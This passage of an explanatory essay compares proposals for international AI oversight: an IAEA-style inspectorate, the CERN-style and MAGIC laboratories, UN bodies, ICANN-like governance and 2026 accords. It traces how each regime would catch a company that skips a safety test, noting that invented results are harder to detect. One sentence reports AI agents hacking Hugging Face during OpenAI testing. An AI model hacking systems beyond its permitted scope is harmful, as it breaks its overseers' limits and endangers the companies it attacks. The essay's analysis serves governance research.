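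The second criticism was that AI is software and can't be inspected like uranium. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which takes huge amounts of hardware and electricity. This is a good answer as long as frontier training needs that much, and Belfield says the whole plan would be much less compelling if it didn't. Some critics also call the IAEA a failure, but Belfield answers that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Wasil and Brundage would mostly agree, but they are concerned about what happens after a violation is detected. Belfield's best answer to that is the threat to withhold chips.

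### The inspectorate and the skipped test

Suppose the hypothetical company's home country belongs to Belfield's agency. The country's law requires the company to notify the regulator before training a frontier model and to share test results. When the model comes out, the agency checks whether the company gave notice, submitted a risk assessment and let outside assessors in. A skipped test would leave a gap in these records, so the agency would have a decent chance of noticing. Invented results would be harder to detect. Checks on the chips wouldn't help, because they show only that the chips are in use.

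The home regulator could block the model's release or stop the company from buying more chips. If the government refused to act, the agency could find the country non-compliant, and other members would stop selling it advanced chips. The company could keep using its existing chips, and its model might stay on sale, but the company would gradually fall behind its competitors.

The threat would be much weaker against the United States. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, but they rely on American military protection, which would make them reluctant to punish the United States. Belfield gives the same reliance as a reason to doubt that allies could run a rival AI project without American participation.

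### CERN, and a laboratory with a monopoly

CERN's member states pay for the laboratory and govern it through a council. Each state has one vote and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. European countries pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them to build, and Belfield argues that training frontier AI models is also becoming too expensive to do alone. But particle physics has few military uses. Rival countries would find it much harder to share a laboratory whose results might help them attack one another.

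*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes well beyond the CERN model. It proposes a laboratory, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, and suggests setting that threshold at 10^24 FLOP. The paper argues that a model might develop dangerous abilities during training, so testing it afterwards could be too late.

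Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new monitoring system within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That works for developers who rent computing power, but Google trains models in its own data centres and would be policing itself.

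The threshold would also have to keep falling. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^24 FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues accept the need to lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring more developers and smaller data centres under the ban.

Researchers at the laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. They would build stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind. They also worry that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and suggest that a small network of laboratories might work better, though it would be somewhat less secure.

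The MAGIC proposal gives few details about how such a powerful institution would be governed. A treaty, perhaps championed by the United States and China, would create MAGIC, and all members would share the benefits. Many countries could join the ban, while only carefully vetted researchers would work on the most advanced models. But the proposal doesn't specify who would sit on a board or how they would vote. CERN's rule of one vote per country would let smaller members outvote both superpowers, and Belfield thinks the United States would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement.

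### A European laboratory without a monopoly

The European version resolves many of these questions, partly because it requires less of other countries. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 plan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe more competitive. The founding members would be European Union and other European Economic Area countries, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join on a lower tier, without access to the most sensitive work.

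A board of national political representatives would have final control. This is meant to keep political control in the open, rather than let governments exert influence behind the scenes of a board that looks neutral. Two independent expert boards would advise the representatives, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on building and releasing models. Governments would set strategy but leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leaders, to reduce the risk of governments favouring projects that helped their own industries.

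Companies would also advise the laboratory but would not control it. They could fund particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property, and build products on the laboratory's models. At first the laboratory would release its models openly. If they became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to vetted companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely.

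The Centre for Future Generations estimates that a CERN-style AI laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies. Funding would have to continue after that because AI chips last only about four years.

The laboratory would be a joint undertaking under EU law. It wouldn't share CERN's legal form, despite the name, because setting up a new intergovernmental organisation could take years. The European supercomputing project EuroHPC, also a joint undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. The EU designed joint undertakings for public-private partnerships, but this one would have only governments on its board, so it would be run much like an intergovernmental organisation.

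### Would a laboratory distract from a treaty?

A laboratory is easier to agree on than a treaty and an inspectorate, because it gives politicians something to fund and open, whereas the other two would have to constrain companies and governments that might not want to be constrained. But a laboratory could use up money, expertise and political attention while companies elsewhere kept training models without inspection. The European plan is especially open to this objection, because it would not restrict those companies and might add another competitor.

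Wasil's account suggests that governments wanting to confine dangerous research to a joint laboratory would also have to build a verification system, to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that an auditing body could complement MAGIC. This argument is convincing for a laboratory with a monopoly, but not for the European one, which would involve no ban on research elsewhere.

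A better defence of the European plan is that its research would include tamper-resistant hardware for checking how people use AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough for remote monitoring could take another two to five years to develop, and until then their treaty would depend on inspectors with physical access. A laboratory working on this hardware would make a treaty easier to enforce, whether or not governments were ready to sign one.

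That defence applies to research on verification but not to training more powerful models. Scher and colleagues include a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their ban, so they would want the treaty to come first. Someone who thinks the danger is less immediate could reasonably start with the laboratory.

### MAGIC and the skipped test

Under MAGIC, the hypothetical company would break the rules by training a model above the threshold, long before it skipped the test. If it rented computing power, the cloud provider should refuse the job. If it owned its data centre, the home government would have to find the training run and stop it. A government that knowingly allowed the run could lose access to AI chips, but only if the other members noticed and the chip-making countries were willing to withhold them.

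MAGIC might also skip a test, perhaps because its members were impatient for a medical breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to verify that its results are safe before releasing them, but they give no outside body the power to check, and no competitor would be allowed to build a comparable model to test its claims. An independent auditor might discover the missing test, but without a board or voting rules, it is unclear who could order the laboratory to stop.

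## How the UN and multistakeholder approaches divide the same roles

Most of the designs so far would start with a few powerful countries. Belfield's inspectorate would leave out China, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would at first give vetoes only to China and the United States. People who want the United Nations to lead object that everyone else would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. People who favour multistakeholder governance worry more that governments alone would make the decisions.

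### The case for the United Nations

Companies in a handful of countries build frontier models, but the effects reach nearly everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that everyone should therefore have a say. In Shanghai in July, he said that a few countries or companies should not govern AI by themselves, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that countries differ greatly in their ability to deal with the dangers.

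Smaller groupings leave out most countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. All 193 UN members can take part in the UN's new AI discussions. Wide membership also leaves developers fewer places to move to avoid the rules, and governments have more reason to enforce rules they helped write.

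The stronger claim, that only a universal body is legitimate, is harder to defend. A UN seat goes to a country's government whether or not that government represents its people. A universally accepted body that couldn't stop a dangerous model would also fail the countries least able to protect themselves. The UN also needs the cooperation of the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks.

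### What the UN has built

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body of 39 experts considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against recommending one at that stage. The experts thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, they proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

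The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General nominates and the Assembly appoints. They serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, much as Ho and colleagues' Commission would. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and excluded military AI from the Panel's remit.

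The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can also attend. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reported that it was not meant to produce a treaty.

Neither body can write binding rules, demand access to a model, inspect a company or punish anyone, but the Panel can issue warnings. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the Panel's finding that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", with or without a malicious user. In September, after AI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during testing by OpenAI, the Panel said safeguards were "unravelling".

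### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the suggested starting point was agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should have common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and that companies also had to be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarises the speech.

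This goes well beyond what the Panel and the Dialogue do now. But Guterres did not say who would do the overseeing or what would happen to a company that failed. The overseer could be a new agency or a network of national testing institutes, which would have very different powers. The next Secretary-General will inherit the deadline. Earlier that month, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, had called the choice of successor critical and said that a key task would be to build on the Panel's first report and on initiatives that Guterres announced in July.

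*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan, which places authority with the UN and gives companies and other groups defined responsibilities within a UN-centred system. The paper comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

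They also criticise export controls, which they think have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. Here they disagree with Trager and Belfield, who both rely on withholding chips or closing markets to punish countries that break the rules. A UN-centred system that gave up those threats would need other ways to punish violations.

### The case for sharing decisions with companies and civil society

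Governments, companies and civil society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron. The declaration opens with the premise of multistakeholder governance, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The civil society signatories included LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and SaferAI, led by Henry Papadatos. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an international forum of governments, independent technical experts and others (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

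Much of the argument is about who has the relevant knowledge. A developer knows things that a diplomat usually doesn't, such as how it trained a model, what went wrong in testing and which safeguards are easy to add. But OpenAI acknowledges in a policy blueprint that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no private company can replicate. A good safety test may need knowledge from both companies and governments.

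Civil society's role is to act as a check on governments and companies. A government might want AI for surveillance and a company might want to keep an accident quiet, so someone with neither interest should take part when they agree on rules. Civil society groups can only do this job if they can see the evidence and have some way to block a bad decision. They can also supply ideas. The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed an international panel to the UN's advisory body, and Hickok and colleagues, who work at the center, say the proposal informed the body's recommendations.

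### How ICANN does it

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, has shared out decisions in this way since 1998. It coordinates the internet's system of names so that a web address leads to the same place everywhere. A nominating committee picks eight of its 16 voting directors. Groups representing address registries, domain-name businesses and internet users pick another seven, and the chief executive has the last seat.

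Domain-name companies, other businesses and non-commercial users work out the policies for domains such as .com, and ICANN's board normally adopts them. Governments advise the board through a committee, and the board needs 60% of its votes to reject advice they all agree on. ICANN enforces its policies by contract. A business needs ICANN's accreditation to register .com names directly, and ICANN can take that accreditation away.

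The main complaint about legitimacy is that the governments' weak position means elected governments can lose to a company in a forum that few of their citizens have heard of. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the domain .amazon. Brazil, Peru and their neighbours objected to a company owning the name of their region. The governments' committee advised against the application, and ICANN turned it down in 2014. Amazon then won before an independent review panel, and in 2019 ICANN let the application go ahead, although the countries still objected.

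Until 2016, critics also objected that ICANN did part of its work under a contract with the US government. China, Russia and others wanted to move its functions to an intergovernmental body. The contract has ended, but participation still favours businesses that can pay staff to follow years of technical meetings. ICANN's defenders can reply that the system works and that no single government controls it.

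ICANN's contracts have force because nearly everyone relies on one central directory of domains. A company can train or release an AI model without being listed in any directory. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which governments control through export law. A multistakeholder AI body could copy ICANN's committees fairly easily, but it would still depend on states for its power.

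### Where the safety researchers stand

The safety researchers mostly want states to make the rules and punish violations. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to license frontier models, and Belfield wants governments to cut off access to chips. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks every country to license AI companies before development and again before release, and to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Aguirre thinks companies have shown almost daily that they can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

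One can favor states without favoring the UN, since the United States and China could each veto Security Council penalties against themselves. Referral to the Council can also be slow. Opponents of the Iranian government exposed its secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not report the case to the Council until February 2006. That delay of three and a half years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the Panel's creation by governments.

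Trager and colleagues proposed domestic rather than international inspectors because of the risk of leaks. That risk would be greater still if 193 governments were entitled to see the inspectors' findings. Some findings would themselves be dangerous to share, such as a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen. The UN Panel avoids this problem because it has no right to see confidential material, but that also limits what it can find out.

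The safety researchers need companies most for their expertise. Companies hold the model weights and know about near misses that outsiders never hear of. Under the safety proposals, companies therefore advise on standards and hand over test results, but someone else makes the final decision. Multistakeholder governance would give companies a share in that decision.

The UN is better suited to the shared assessment of evidence, which needs wide trust but no access to trade secrets, than to inspecting developers. A small group of states could carry out inspections while the UN assessed the evidence, although countries outside the group would have to accept the group's inspection findings without being able to check them.

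### Four arrangements from 2026

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of voluntary commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards.

The Accord includes Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But no other government is a party, and it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amount to telling companies to police themselves. That is a little harsh given the external audits, though much depends on who picks the auditors and who reads their reports. The White House is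 considering whether to make the framework binding.

**The Paris Call.** The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The Dutch government's version, published the next day as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. It also adds verification to the list of urgent priorities.

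Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the declaration's strictness depends on those authorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that neither the United States nor China signed.

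On 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on technical standards for frontier AI, including AI that helps to develop its own successors. The work would build on safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya, and run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. The standards would cover how to measure automated AI research, when humans must review it, and how to classify and report incidents.

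OpenAI says its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is much weaker than the inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023, which could have restricted deployment. China has no institute on the list, but American and Chinese officials were separately discussing a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*).

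OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

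An AI company could decline to join the new authority or leave it, whereas American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea of the new authority (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so Meta may well stay outside it.

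### Should companies write their own rules?

The companies say they would prefer not to do this alone. According to Stan, they first wanted federal oversight. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called on 9 September for mandatory safety requirements in the United States. On its policy page, OpenAI promises a voluntary effort now, "with or without government support". It also wants companies and countries to share practices so that test results from one are meaningful to another.

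Legislation takes years and the companies know which tests are useful, so there is good reason to begin. OpenAI adds that global standards shouldn't favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that academics and developers of open models should have a say.

But a company that helps to write a standard can still push for one it already meets, or one that smaller rivals can't afford. Governments may also treat a voluntary scheme as a reason to put off a law. The companies could address much of this by giving outsiders a majority on the board, publishing audit results and keeping members out of decisions about themselves, as Gavi does with funding. The standard would bind a developer that refused to join only if a government made it law. OpenAI says it wants this in the United States but would let other countries decide for themselves.

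### The skipped test at the UN and under the Paris Call

The UN bodies would probably learn from the news that the hypothetical company had skipped the test. The Panel could discuss it in its next report, and other governments could complain at the next Dialogue, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could order the company to run the test. A government could take the case to the Security Council as a threat to peace, but the company's home country could block any sanctions if it had a veto. Guterres's framework might change this, depending on what powers governments gave the overseer.

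If the company and its home government had both signed the Paris Call, someone would be more likely to discover the violation. An employee could use the whistleblower channel, or an outside evaluator could ask for the missing result, provided the company had agreed that an evaluation was appropriate. The company would have broken its promise to follow national safety standards, and its own government would be responsible for acting on that. If that government ignored the violation, the other signatories could raise the alarm and use any laws they had to keep the model out of their markets.
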